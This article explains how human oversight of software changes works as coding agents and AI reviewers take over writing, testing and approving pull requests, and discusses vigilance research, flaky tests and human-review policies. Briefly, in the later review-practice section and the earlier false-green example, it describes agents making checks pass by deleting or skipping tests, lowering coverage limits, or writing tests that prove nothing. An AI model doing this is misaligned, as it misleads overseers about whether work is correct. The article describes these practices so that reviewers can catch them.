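# Human oversight of software changed by automated pipelines and AI agents

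## How a code change reaches users and where people can look

Human oversight of software is people's checking of changes to a program, before and after they reach users, and their power to refuse or reverse them. For a long time this mostly meant that programmers read one another's code and testers tried out a finished version before the company shipped it. Over the past two decades companies have handed much of this work to automated systems, which can test a change within minutes and release it the same day. More recently, they have also started using coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write, run and test code over many steps without a person directing each one. People are still formally responsible for what ships, but they read a smaller share of the code.

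### From a request to a release

An online shop might promise free shipping on orders of 50 dollars or more but charge shipping on an order of exactly 50 dollars, because the code checks for "more than 50" instead of "50 or more". The fix is one character long, but it goes through the same steps as a change of a thousand lines.

An engineer can edit the line by hand or ask a coding agent to do it. Either way, the result is a pull request, a set of code changes that its author submits for checking before it joins the shared code. Asking an agent is now usual on the team that builds Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reported in July that an agent which takes requests in the workplace chat program Slack lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. While the work is still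 in the agent's session, a person who opens that session can see the request, the edited line and the output of every command. Nobody else has received the change yet, so stopping it leaves nothing to undo elsewhere. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes a routine for checking the change at this stage. Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent, starting without the first one's working history, reads the diff, the list of lines added and removed.

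The pull request is a page on a platform such as GitHub, with the diff, a description and a thread for comments. It is the main place where a second person can look. People used to open pull requests deliberately, but agents now do it as one step in a longer sequence. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, describes a single command that commits the user's pending changes, opens the pull request in the user's name, reviews it and fixes the problems it judges to be real. It then watches the request for up to seven days and works on failed checks, conflicts and comments. Osmani warns that people are sometimes surprised when the command commits all their pending changes. It does leave out files whose names look like secrets and files that set rules for the agent, and a user can press Escape before the commit or end the watch later. In the shop's case, the diff may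 change between Monday, when the engineer sees it, and Tuesday, when a colleague opens it.

Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each submitted change. CI ends in a green or red mark, with a log that anyone on the team can open. A red mark usually blocks the change until someone repairs it, although a person with enough rights can often override the block. Either mark can mislead. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, so a red mark may not mean that the change is faulty. A false green is a recorded pass although the check failed, did not run or tested nothing relevant. Suppose the agent that repaired the shop's comparison also wrote a test with a basket of 60 dollars. The test passes, but it would have passed before the repair too. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou leaves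 line-by-line reading to review agents but still does not trust a green check when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests.

A reviewer then reads the diff, comments, and approves the change or asks for another version. Most teams enforce this step through branch protection, which are platform rules that block a merge until set conditions are met, such as an approval and a passed check. The reviewer of the shop's one-character diff can ask a question that no test covers, such as whether the 50 dollars include tax, and can refuse the change until someone answers. The reviewer can also approve the change without commenting, which is called a silent approval. The record of a silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the diff for ten minutes or not at all.

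The reviewer may also be an AI system, called an AI reviewer, that comments on a proposed change and, in some setups, approves it. On the Claude Code team, according to Wang, several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate pass checks for security problems. Any open finding blocks the merge. A classifier then assigns the change to a risk tier, a class of changes that require the same level of human checking. On this team, that level is zero, one or two people.

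The merge adds the change to the shared code. A person can merge it manually, or the platform's auto-merge setting can do so as soon as the conditions are met. Busy teams use a merge queue, which first reruns the checks on the latest version of the code with the change applied, because two changes that pass separately can still break each other. Before the merge, a person can stop the shop's repair by not approving or merging it. After the merge, somebody has to remove it, usually with a revert, which is a new change that undoes the old one.

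Some tests take too long to run on every pull request. Teams run these nightly tests on a timer, usually overnight, and expect people to read the results the next day. By morning, the shipping repair is in the shared code along with the previous day's other changes, so a failure does not by itself show which change caused it. Whoever reads the results can still hold back the release if it has not gone out. Under continuous delivery, the practice of keeping software releasable at all times and releasing it often in small automated steps, users may already have the repair.

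A careful team releases a code change in stages. In a canary release, a small share of users or machines gets the change first, and the team releases it more widely only if measurements stay normal. People can watch the graphs and halt the rollout. The Claude Code team also adds a switch, called a flag, that turns new behaviour off without another release. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and the "stable" edition trails the "latest" one. However, a canary release can only reveal problems that affect what the team measures. If the agent had reversed the shop's comparison, so that customers paid for shipping only on large orders, no page would crash and the error rate would stay flat. To notice the mistake, somebody would have to be watching shipping revenue or complaints.

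After full release, people can look only at the running program's logs and the alerts that fire when a metric crosses a limit. At Anthropic, the author of a Claude Code change and the engineer on call both monitor these, and can switch off the flag or roll back the release. By then they are seeing effects, and the one-character edit that caused them was made several steps earlier, among many other changes.

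### Oversight and sign-off

Oversight is meaningful when a person has all of the information, time, skill and authority needed to notice a bad change and to stop or undo it. Being able to look at each of these steps is not enough. For example, an engineer on call at night may have full authority to roll back a release but no idea which change to suspect. A junior colleague who reads the diff carefully may still miss a mistake because they don't know the tax rules.

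A formal sign-off is only a record that a person or a program approved a change. A developer who knows the shop's pricing and has fifteen minutes to review the shipping repair provides meaningful oversight if they ask whether the threshold applies before or after discounts and hold the merge until the author replies. A manager with forty requests waiting who approves the same repair from a phone between meetings provides only a sign-off, but GitHub displays both approvals the same way.

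Agents have most obviously reduced the time reviewers have for each change. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, argues that review used to keep pace without anyone designing it to, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents now write code faster than seniors can read it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year, and that customers said many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads". Anthropic had a reason to stress the shortage of review time because it was announcing an AI reviewer, but reviewers still have less time per line when output grows and their reading speed does not.

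The information reviewers use is also changing. The team that built Anthropic's new system for storing and tracking code still reviews every change to it, but now examines the change's intent instead of reading every line, according to the company's account quoted in the newsletter Second Thoughts. How much oversight this preserves depends on where the faults are. The shop's repair is intended to give free shipping from 50 dollars up in both the correct version and the reversed one. A reviewer who checks intent would catch a wrong promise to customers but could easily miss a wrong symbol in the code.

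A team can require approval for every change and still not have a person approve it, if nobody has checked the platform's settings. Anthropic's guidance for teams that bring AI into their reviews explains that GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the required number. It recommends requiring approval from code owners, the people in charge of a given part of the code, and making sure that every part has an owner and every owner is human. Teams should also cancel approvals when new commits arrive, disable ways to bypass the rules, and keep the owners' login credentials away from agents. With all of these measures in place, a team knows that a person approved the change, but not whether that person read it.

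### What changed in 2026

Anthropic (2026) reported that merges in its source control system, which stores code and its history, rose from an average of about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 a day by September. At one minute each, reading 30,000 changes would take 500 hours, or a full working day for about sixty people.

Anthropic's chart of daily merges, as described by Willison (2026) in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, starts at about 1,000 per weekday in January, passes 10,000 by mid-August, stands near 17,000 in early September and peaks at 30,401 on 9 September. The chart supports 30,000 as a level Anthropic reached in September, not as the month's average. Between late May and mid-July, requests in an in-house review tool almost fully replaced ordinary pull requests. If the new tool encourages smaller changes, some of the growth comes from splitting the same work into more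 merges. Measuring the amount of code merged reduces this problem. Kwa (2026), writing at the AI evaluation group METR, cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though that quarter ended before the steepest rise in daily merges.

Google's shared codebase was already receiving about 40,000 changes on a typical workday in the mid-2010s, more than half of them from automated systems, but over 25,000 developers worked on it. No company can find and train ten times as many reviewers between May and September.

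Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the load on the company's continuous integration (CI) system, which automatically builds and tests code changes, rose 25-fold in six months. Most organisations have seen much slower growth. GitLab (2026), which runs a code platform that competes with GitHub, reported that its customers pushed code 50% more often than a year earlier and created 40% more CI pipelines. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the software company's merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and incidents grew roughly in line with them. Agents also open many pull requests on public platforms. Amplifying, a site that tracks pull requests marked as an agent's work, counted about 93,700 per weekday from Claude Code between May and October, with an estimated 28,600 from OpenAI's Codex and 10,700 from Cursor.

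The other change is in who may approve. Automated approval predates the current products. GitHub Actions, the platform's tool for running scripts, could submit approvals that counted toward the required number. GitHub (2022) gave administrators a setting to prevent this because it worried that a user could meet the approval requirement with a script and merge a change that no other user had reviewed. It left the old behaviour on by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

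In 2026 vendors offered approvals based on an AI system's reading of the code. Anthropic's Code Review did not approve anything when it came out in March, and the company presented it as support for human reviewers (InfoQ, 2026). On 27 August GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews by Copilot, its AI assistant, to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. On 1 September GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval could count toward a repository's required approvals. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they do a human reviewer's.

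Anthropic followed with Claude Ship, which its list of announcements dates to 23 November. Claude Ship is a set of agents that review pull requests, repair them and approve those that a team's written policy allows. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that, with auto-merge on and a suitable policy, a pull request can be merged without human involvement. The approving agent is in beta, and Anthropic advises most customers to begin in an observe-only mode. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company's reasoning that having a person approve every change is "easy to keep up with when people write every line".

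Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* retells one of Anthropic's examples, which is about as small as the shop's shipping fault. A documentation page had misled a customer about which usage data a certain access key could retrieve. A product manager asked the agent in Slack whether anyone was working on a fix, and the agent opened a pull request to correct the page. Code Review found nothing that should block the change, a documentation reviewer signed off, the approving agent passed it, and it merged that evening. It is hard to object to this process for a paragraph of documentation. The dispute is over how risky a change can be and still be handled the same way.

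Some programmers think a person should understand every change before it merges, whoever or whatever wrote it. Others think people should check the risky changes and a sample of the rest. Meta's RADAR system divides the work in a similar way. According to the newsletter DX, it reviews selected lower-risk changes automatically and sends riskier ones to people. Still others think people should specify what the software must do and let machines verify that it does it.

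Much of this disagreement comes down to four questions of fact:

- How much human review do agent-written changes get, and what does that review catch?
- Do AI reviewers find the faults that people and AI authors miss?
- Does a passed check or a recorded approval show that anyone looked?
- Can a team catch and undo a fault after the merge, before it does serious harm?

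## Why people stop reading test results and logs that are usually fine

People stop opening a page of nightly test results once it has been green, or wrongly red, for long enough, even though it may take only two minutes to read. This differs from code review, where people have reason to skip some code because there is more than they can read. Psychologists have studied similar lapses since the Second World War in radar operators, plant operators and people who search medical images. Only some of their findings apply well to software work.

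### Watching and searching for rare events

In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the task he built to reproduce the problem. Observers watched a line like a clock hand move in steps across a white background for two hours and had to report its rare double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more gradually, according to the National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Later experiments found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

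Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A manager's email asking the team to keep an eye on the nightly tests probably won't work either.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of such decisions, separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference between the average impressions made by signals and non-signals, divided by the standard deviation of those impressions. The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the observer reports a signal. Observers may miss more signals because their sensitivity has dropped or because they now demand stronger evidence.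 Many studies found only the change in criterion, and the National Academies chapter suggests that observers may just be learning how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate discuss another possibility, raised by Jerison and Pickett in 1963, that observers stop looking at the display.

Failing to look is the part of Mackworth's finding that most resembles leaving a results page unread. The rest applies less well, because his double jump was over in a moment, whereas a failed test stays on the page until somebody opens it, and nobody stares at a results page for two hours. The half-hour limit is more relevant to an engineer who watches live graphs during a canary release, but it may not hold even there. In experiments with 6 to 36 signal sources, Adams and colleagues found little or no decline over several hours, although their observers still missed signals.

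Reading a log is more like searching an X-ray than like the older vigilance tasks, because an X-ray stays in view until the reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this contrast between medical screening and vigilance tasks. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also more likely to miss targets when they are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches, and attributed the misses at low prevalence mainly to mind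 wandering.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was mixing in short bursts where targets were common and searchers got feedback, though this also produced more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known targets, which is like planting faults for code reviewers to find, did no better than having two people screen each image.

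In software, this research applies best to someone scanning a raw log for one unusual line among thousands of ordinary ones. It applies less to a failed test, because the test system has already done the search and marked the result red, so the reader only has to decide whether to believe it.

### Checking a system that usually works

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on process plants and aircraft cockpits to argue that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate and with monitoring the automatic system. Since nobody can watch for rare abnormalities for long, designers add an alarm. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working, but operators do not check a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People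 can likewise tick "nightly results reviewed" on a daily checklist without taking in the results.

Bainbridge also observed that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Somebody who steps in only when the automation fails lacks that knowledge. Similarly, a developer who hasn't opened the nightly test results for months may not know which failures are new, which are old, and which appeared when the team moved to another server.

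Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies, not an experiment, and industrial plants differ from test suites. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen applies the paper to AI agents and advises caution with some of its recommendations. One difference is that a reactor operator may have seconds to respond, while a nightly test failure can usually wait until morning. But checking something that has worked for months is hard however much time there is to respond, so the same difficulty applies to software.

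Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on it and on automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation instead of looking for evidence. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Most developers work under these conditions, since they have to read test results while working on features with deadlines. The review covers operators of automated systems and decision aids, so it suggests why developers would skip test results but doesn't estimate how often they do.

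### How many red results are real

People may also ignore test failures because most of them are false, meaning that the test fails although nothing is wrong with the product. Suppose a team runs 10,000 tests every night, and each has a 0.1% chance of a false failure. That produces an average of ten false failures a night. If a regression, a fault in something that used to work, appears once every ten nights and makes one test fail, the team sees about 100 false failures for every real one.

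Over ten nights the team sees 100 false failures and one real one, so about 1% of the failures are real. At ten minutes per investigation, it spends almost 17 hours to find one regression. Anybody who dismisses every failure without looking will be right 99% of the time.

The usual remedy is to rerun each failed test automatically and report only those that fail again. The chance that a test fails falsely twice is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Over ten nights and 100,000 test runs, that leaves an average of 0.1 false failures. The real regression fails both times, so about nine in ten reported failures are real.

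The improvement from rerunning failed tests depends on false failures being independent, meaning that a test that has just failed falsely is no more likely than usual to do so again. If the test lab's network is down, a rerun one minute later will probably fail too. The benefit is much smaller even if only one false failure in ten repeats.

| Over ten nights | False failures left | Real regressions left | Share of red results that are real |
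|---|---|---|---|
| No rerun | 100 | 1 | about 1% |
| One rerun, false failures independent | 0.1 | 1 | about 91% |
| One rerun, one false failure in ten repeats | 10 | 1 | about 9% |

Reruns also hide real faults that appear only some of the time. Suppose two orders placed at the same instant sometimes overwrite each other, and the test for this fails in 20% of runs. Without reruns, the team would wait five nights on average for a red result. If the team reruns each failed test once, the result is red only when the test fails twice in a row, which happens 4% of the time. The average wait would then be 25 nights, and the fault would have a 29% chance of staying hidden for 30 nights.

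A team can recover some of this information by keeping the first result of every test, even when the test passes on the rerun. If the team flags every test whose first run failed on at least two of ten nights, it has a 62% chance of flagging the 20% fault in that time. If false failures are independent and occur at a rate of 0.1%, it would also flag, on average, fewer than one healthy test in the whole suite. In real suites, though, false failures cluster in particular tests, which would be flagged repeatedly.

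### What developers do with flaky tests

Some large companies have had at least as much noise as the imaginary team. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that almost 16% of Google's tests had some flakiness, and that about 84% of the observed changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) examined Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and found an average of 250 flaky tests per build, against one fault-revealing test per failing build. Chromium expected developers to investigate only failures that persisted across five reruns. A fault that makes a test fail in 20% of runs would make it fail all five reruns about three times in 10,000.

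In some projects, flakiness is not the main cause of test failures. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) cites a study of projects on the CI service Travis in which 18% of test suite executions failed and only 13% of those failures were flaky. This share may be lower than Google's partly because Google counted changes from pass to fail, whereas counting every failed run adds another failure each time a broken build is tested. The 2026 paper itself deals with genuine failures unrelated to the developer's own change, such as those that occur when a colleague has already broken the shared code. A rerun doesn't clear these failures, but for the developer who submitted the change, they are another kind of failure that someone else has to fix.

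Surveys and interviews suggest that developers learn to discount failures from flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. In *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), 88 developers, or 73% of those surveyed, reported that a flaky test is no longer fully reliable. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) found that developers rerun failures without analysing them, and that they lose trust in failing tests more than in passing ones. They are therefore less likely to question a pass, even though a flaky suite can also pass wrongly.

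Tests sometimes fail intermittently because the product has an intermittent fault. A practitioner interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) investigated a customer's complaint by rerunning the test for the faulty code many times and eventually reproduced the bug. Other participants described intermittent product faults that teams had labelled as flaky tests and shipped to users.

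These are people's own accounts, and they don't show how common such escapes are. Google (2016) told a reader that it kept no accurate count of how often flaky tests masked real bugs. The best measurement of the risk comes from nine months of Chromium test failures. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) found that ignoring every failure of a flaky test would have missed 76% of the true regression faults. Many of the tests that raised false alarms also found real bugs, so a team that deletes or ignores its flaky tests loses much of its protection.

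Investigating everything also takes a lot of time. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), a study of the open-source cloud software OpenStack, cites an industrial finding that flaky tests take up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time, or an hour in a 40-hour week. Reruns cost little by comparison, but they do use computing time. According to *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026), engineers at the software company SAP report that reruns for its database SAP HANA use 500 hours of computing a day on the main branch alone, equivalent to about 21 machines running around the clock.

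Software can do some of the sorting. *230,439 Test Failures Later* found that flaky failures in 22 open-source Java projects were extremely repetitive and tended to match earlier failures of the same test or of others. A tool could group the familiar failures and leave people the unfamiliar ones. However, *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* found that neither test code nor CI logs were enough to diagnose some tests, which required further evidence from running them.

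### Results that arrive the next morning

Nightly tests also add delay, because the results arrive after the developer has moved on to other work. In *Automated System-Level Software Testing of Industrial Networked Embedded Systems*, Strandberg (2021) studied nightly testing at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment where he worked. He and his colleagues also interviewed twelve practitioners at five companies. The main problems they identified included poor feedback and difficulty finding a failure's root cause.

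At Westermo, test results became harder to read after the company began developing each feature in its own branch, a separate copy of the code. More branches competed for the same test equipment, so each had fewer results. Nightly testing also failed to finish on time, and some tests were left out. Strandberg's team built a tool that ranks tests by priority before each run. The runs then finished on time, and two thirds of the failing tests moved into the first third of the suite. Strandberg acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily check such results, because they come from the company's own data and tools.

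His team also analysed more than half a million test verdicts from nine months of nightly runs and measured how intermittently each test failed. Intermittent failures often took more effort to trace than consistent ones, and fixing them often resolved fewer failures in other tests. A developer who is short of time therefore has good reason to start with the consistent failures. The intermittent ones then remain in the results every morning, even though some were caused by faults in the product's own software or hardware.

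### Knight Capital's 97 emails

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a faulty software release. Its own systems had been sending emails about the fault since before the market opened. This account comes from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US stock market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

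Knight was adding a feature to the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 Knight installed the new code in stages on seven of eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

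Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight employees. The emails named the order program and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them. When trading started, orders reaching the eighth server switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because its check for when to stop no longer worked. Knight made about four million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders.

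Senior staff saw an unusual position building as the market opened. The monitoring screen raised no automatic alarms, did not show each account's limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. While trying to repair the system, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so Power Peg started up on those too. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

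The SEC order shows that reading the emails was not part of anybody's monitoring routine. It gives no count of similar emails on ordinary days, so it can't show whether earlier false alarms had taught staff to ignore them. The wording may not have helped, because an employee who knew that Knight had abandoned Power Peg nine years earlier might have taken "Power Peg disabled" as good news. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by including the messages in its system monitoring or by doing a simple second check of the installation.

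### Failures that send no message

Knight's emails arrived, but a nightly job that never starts sends nothing, and its results page may show no failures or still display the previous night's green marks. A run that stops halfway can also appear to have passed if the page lists only failures. Developers are unlikely to investigate, because they trust passes more than failures. The remedies below are based on how such failures arise, not on trials comparing teams that used the remedies with teams that didn't.

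A nightly test job can send a message each time it finishes, giving the number of tests completed, so that a missing message shows the job may not have run. A separate machine alerts somebody if the message hasn't arrived by, say, seven in the morning or if the number has dropped. This machine has to be separate because a power cut that stops the tests could otherwise stop the alert too. Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" where people must notice a rare event quickly, and wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously.

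The signal can arrive on time and still be wrong. If a faulty script records every result as a pass, the count will look normal, and similar scripts can allow a bad change to be merged. A test that is meant to fail, with an assertion that can never be true, such as 1 = 2, catches this. It should run every night, and its failure should be reported the same way as a real one. If the test passes or its alert does not arrive, the alarm is broken. A program should check for this failure and notify people only when it is missing. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system, and showing people a fake failure every morning could have the same effect.

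Muting a test, so that its failures no longer block a change or notify anybody, is reasonable for a few days while somebody repairs it. But nothing reminds the team to unmute it. Suppose the online shop mutes its test of the free-shipping threshold in March because a payment service is slow. In June a coding agent reverses the comparison and the test fails, but nobody hears about it. Every mute should have an owner and an expiry date. On that date the test starts blocking changes again unless the owner repairs it, deletes it or gives a reason for an extension. The test should keep running while muted so that the team can see whether it fails more often.

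Warnings accumulate because they do not stop the run. If a log contains 400 of them every night, a new one is a rare target among hundreds of similar lines, and Wolfe's searchers did badly at finding rare targets. The team can set the system to show only warnings that were absent the night before and to fail the run if the total rises. The team can also remove the kinds of warning that nobody has ever acted on.

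A limit on false alarms does the same for red results. If the imaginary team wants at least half of its red results to be real without relying on reruns, it can have only one false failure in ten nights, or one in 100,000 test runs. That is a hundred times lower than the rate it started with. When the suite exceeds its limit, the team puts repairing tests ahead of writing new ones. The limit becomes more important as agents submit more changes. If test runs and real faults both grow tenfold, the share of red results that are real stays at 1%, but the morning's list grows from 10 to 100. People's habits may also persist after false alarms become less frequent. In several experiments in the National Academies chapter, people who had trained with rare signals went on detecting fewer of them, even after signals became common.

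These alerts don't help if they go to a group that generally doesn't read them, as Knight's emails did. Each night's results need a named owner with time set aside to review them, since people become complacent when other work competes for their attention. Teams can rotate the role and later tell each owner which failures were real, because breaks and feedback both helped in Mackworth's experiments. Owners should record a cause for every red result instead of ticking a box, although a hurried owner can still write "flaky" without looking. They also need the authority to hold the day's release while they find the cause.

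## The view that a person should understand every change

Programmers who want a person to understand every change before it merges would rather merge fewer changes than drop the requirement.

### Why read everything

Reading can find faults that tests miss. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns reviewers about code that compiles and passes every test but is still wrong, for example because it lacks a permission check on a path that no test covers. A reviewer can also know things that an agent doesn't because nobody put them in the repository, such as what caused last year's outage.

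Review also spreads knowledge of the code. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) asks how an on-call engineer will debug a change at two in the morning if its author can't explain why it works. Osmani's rule is "Never commit code you can't explain".

A person who understands a change can also answer for it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests written largely by AI. One wrote, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output".

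Only one person needs to understand a change to answer for it, and that can be the developer who ran the agent. At least one other person must understand it for knowledge of the change to spread. A second reader also helps to find faults, because a developer who misunderstood the task will probably overlook the same mistake in the result.

### Rules that ask for understanding

Open-source projects have written this view into their rules for contributors. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 AI policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. They found that 83% permit or encourage AI-written code and 15% forbid it. Two thirds require a high level of human involvement, and 43% make the human contributor accountable. Of the 92 files devoted to AI policy, projects created 8 in 2025 and 84 in 2026.

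The two-thirds figure somewhat overstates support for understanding every change, because it also includes projects that ask for review or testing. It also covers only the projects where the search found a policy, about an eighth of the 2,000. Some projects do explicitly require understanding. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) quotes the web-testing project Selenium: "You must read, review, and understand all AI-assisted output before requesting review". The Python tool uv does not allow autonomous agents and requires a person who understands the AI's work. By contrast, Gemini Voyager, a small browser extension project, tells contributors that they need not fully understand every line.

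LLVM, a project whose code many compilers use, lets contributors use any tool but requires them to read and review everything a language model wrote before asking anyone else to review it. Contributors remain the authors and should be able to answer questions about the work. New contributors should start with changes small enough to understand fully. One aim of the proposal, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, was to help maintainers, the people who run the project, push back against unwanted contributions.

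Even if a contributor understands a change, a second person may not review it. The analytics company PostHog tells contributors to understand their code, test it and be ready to explain it, but its *10,000 PRs a month is easy* argues that people don't need to review every pull request.

Some security standards call for a second person to review code changes. SLSA, an industry framework for protecting software from tampering, requires two trusted people to agree to each change at the highest level of its rules for source code. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, requires manual code reviews to involve someone other than the author. These rules make it harder for one person to slip in harmful code, but they can't ensure that the second person understands the change. Under SLSA, a silent approval can count as agreement.

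### How a team can put the rule into practice

The usual first step is to keep changes small. *Pomona* (2026) describes how a team at Bloomberg enforces this for an agent that proposes small improvements to existing code. The team set a limit of 100 changed lines, and an automatic check rejects anything larger. Line counts are only a rough guide, since the shop's one-character repair can do more harm than a long change to its documentation. GitHub's guide therefore also recommends asking for a smaller pull request if the original touches more than five unrelated files, or if the reviewer cannot describe its purpose in one sentence.

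Small changes can still arrive faster than people can read them, so some projects limit how many pull requests a contributor may have open. The coding tool Kilo Code sets the limit at three. The website builder Docusaurus requires contributors to discuss significant changes before submitting them. A company could apply a similar limit to its own developers, so that an agent cannot start another task while three of a developer's pull requests are waiting for review.

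The developer who ran the agent should be the first to read the result, as LLVM requires. A reviewer can check whether they did by asking them a question, such as why the shop compares the total before applying discounts, but an agent can write the answer too. This may be one reason 28% of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied forbid AI in comments and discussions, including some policies that welcome AI-written code.

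The developer should also show that the change was run. Osmani proposes a short "PR contract" in which the developer gives the purpose of the change, proof that it works, its risk, the parts AI wrote, and one or two places where a person should look closely. The proof can be test results, screenshots or logs. For the shipping repair, a log of checkouts at $49.99, $50.00 and $50.01 would be more useful than a statement that all tests passed.

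Reviewers want more than passing tests. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed CI. For a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52% were likely to accept a person's work and 20% were likely to accept an AI's. The gap may overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI came second and specifically mentioned a human explanation.

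GitHub's guide tells reviewers to look at changes to tests and CI settings before the application code. An agent can make a failing check pass by deleting a test, skipping it or lowering the share of code that tests must cover. Any of these should block the change until someone justifies it. The reviewer should then require a new test that fails on the old code. In the shop example, a test with a basket of exactly 50 dollars would do this, but the 60-dollar test passes on the old code too.

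The guide puts these checks into a ten-minute routine. The reviewer first spends two minutes sizing up the change, then one on CI, two searching for new functions that duplicate existing ones, three following the most important path from input to output, and two checking security and asking for missing evidence. This is a practical compromise, but a reviewer who follows only one path has not understood the whole change.

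### How much code a person can read

Most of this advice comes from experience, but researchers have long studied how much code people review at once and how fast they read it. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspections, in which a small group prepared separately and then went through the code together at roughly 150 lines an hour. Thirty years later SmartBear, a company that sold review software, published a study of about 2,500 reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco. Reviewers reported fewer defects per line when they read faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour or took on more than a few hundred lines at once. SmartBear advised reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

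The Cisco study counted the defects that reviewers reported, but the total number of defects was unknown. Some reviewers may also have read slowly because the code was bad, and if so, slowing down would help other reviewers less than the results suggest. Later research also favours small changes. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a 2017 study in which larger changes did worse on every measure of review effectiveness, and a 2019 study in which reviewers were more effective on smaller changes. It also quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large.

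However, splitting a change does not always help reviewers find more faults. In an experiment reported in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), 28 developers reviewed a change of about 100 lines in seven files that contained three planted functional faults. Those who received the change in separate parts reported fewer false problems but did not find more of the real faults. The change was fairly small, so splitting a 1,000-line change might help more.

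These results allow a rough estimate of how many people it would take to read every change at the largest scale, the 30,000 merges a day that Anthropic reached in September. The estimate has to use another company's figures for the size of each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company, reports a median pull request of 61 lines in April 2026, up from 35 in early 2025.

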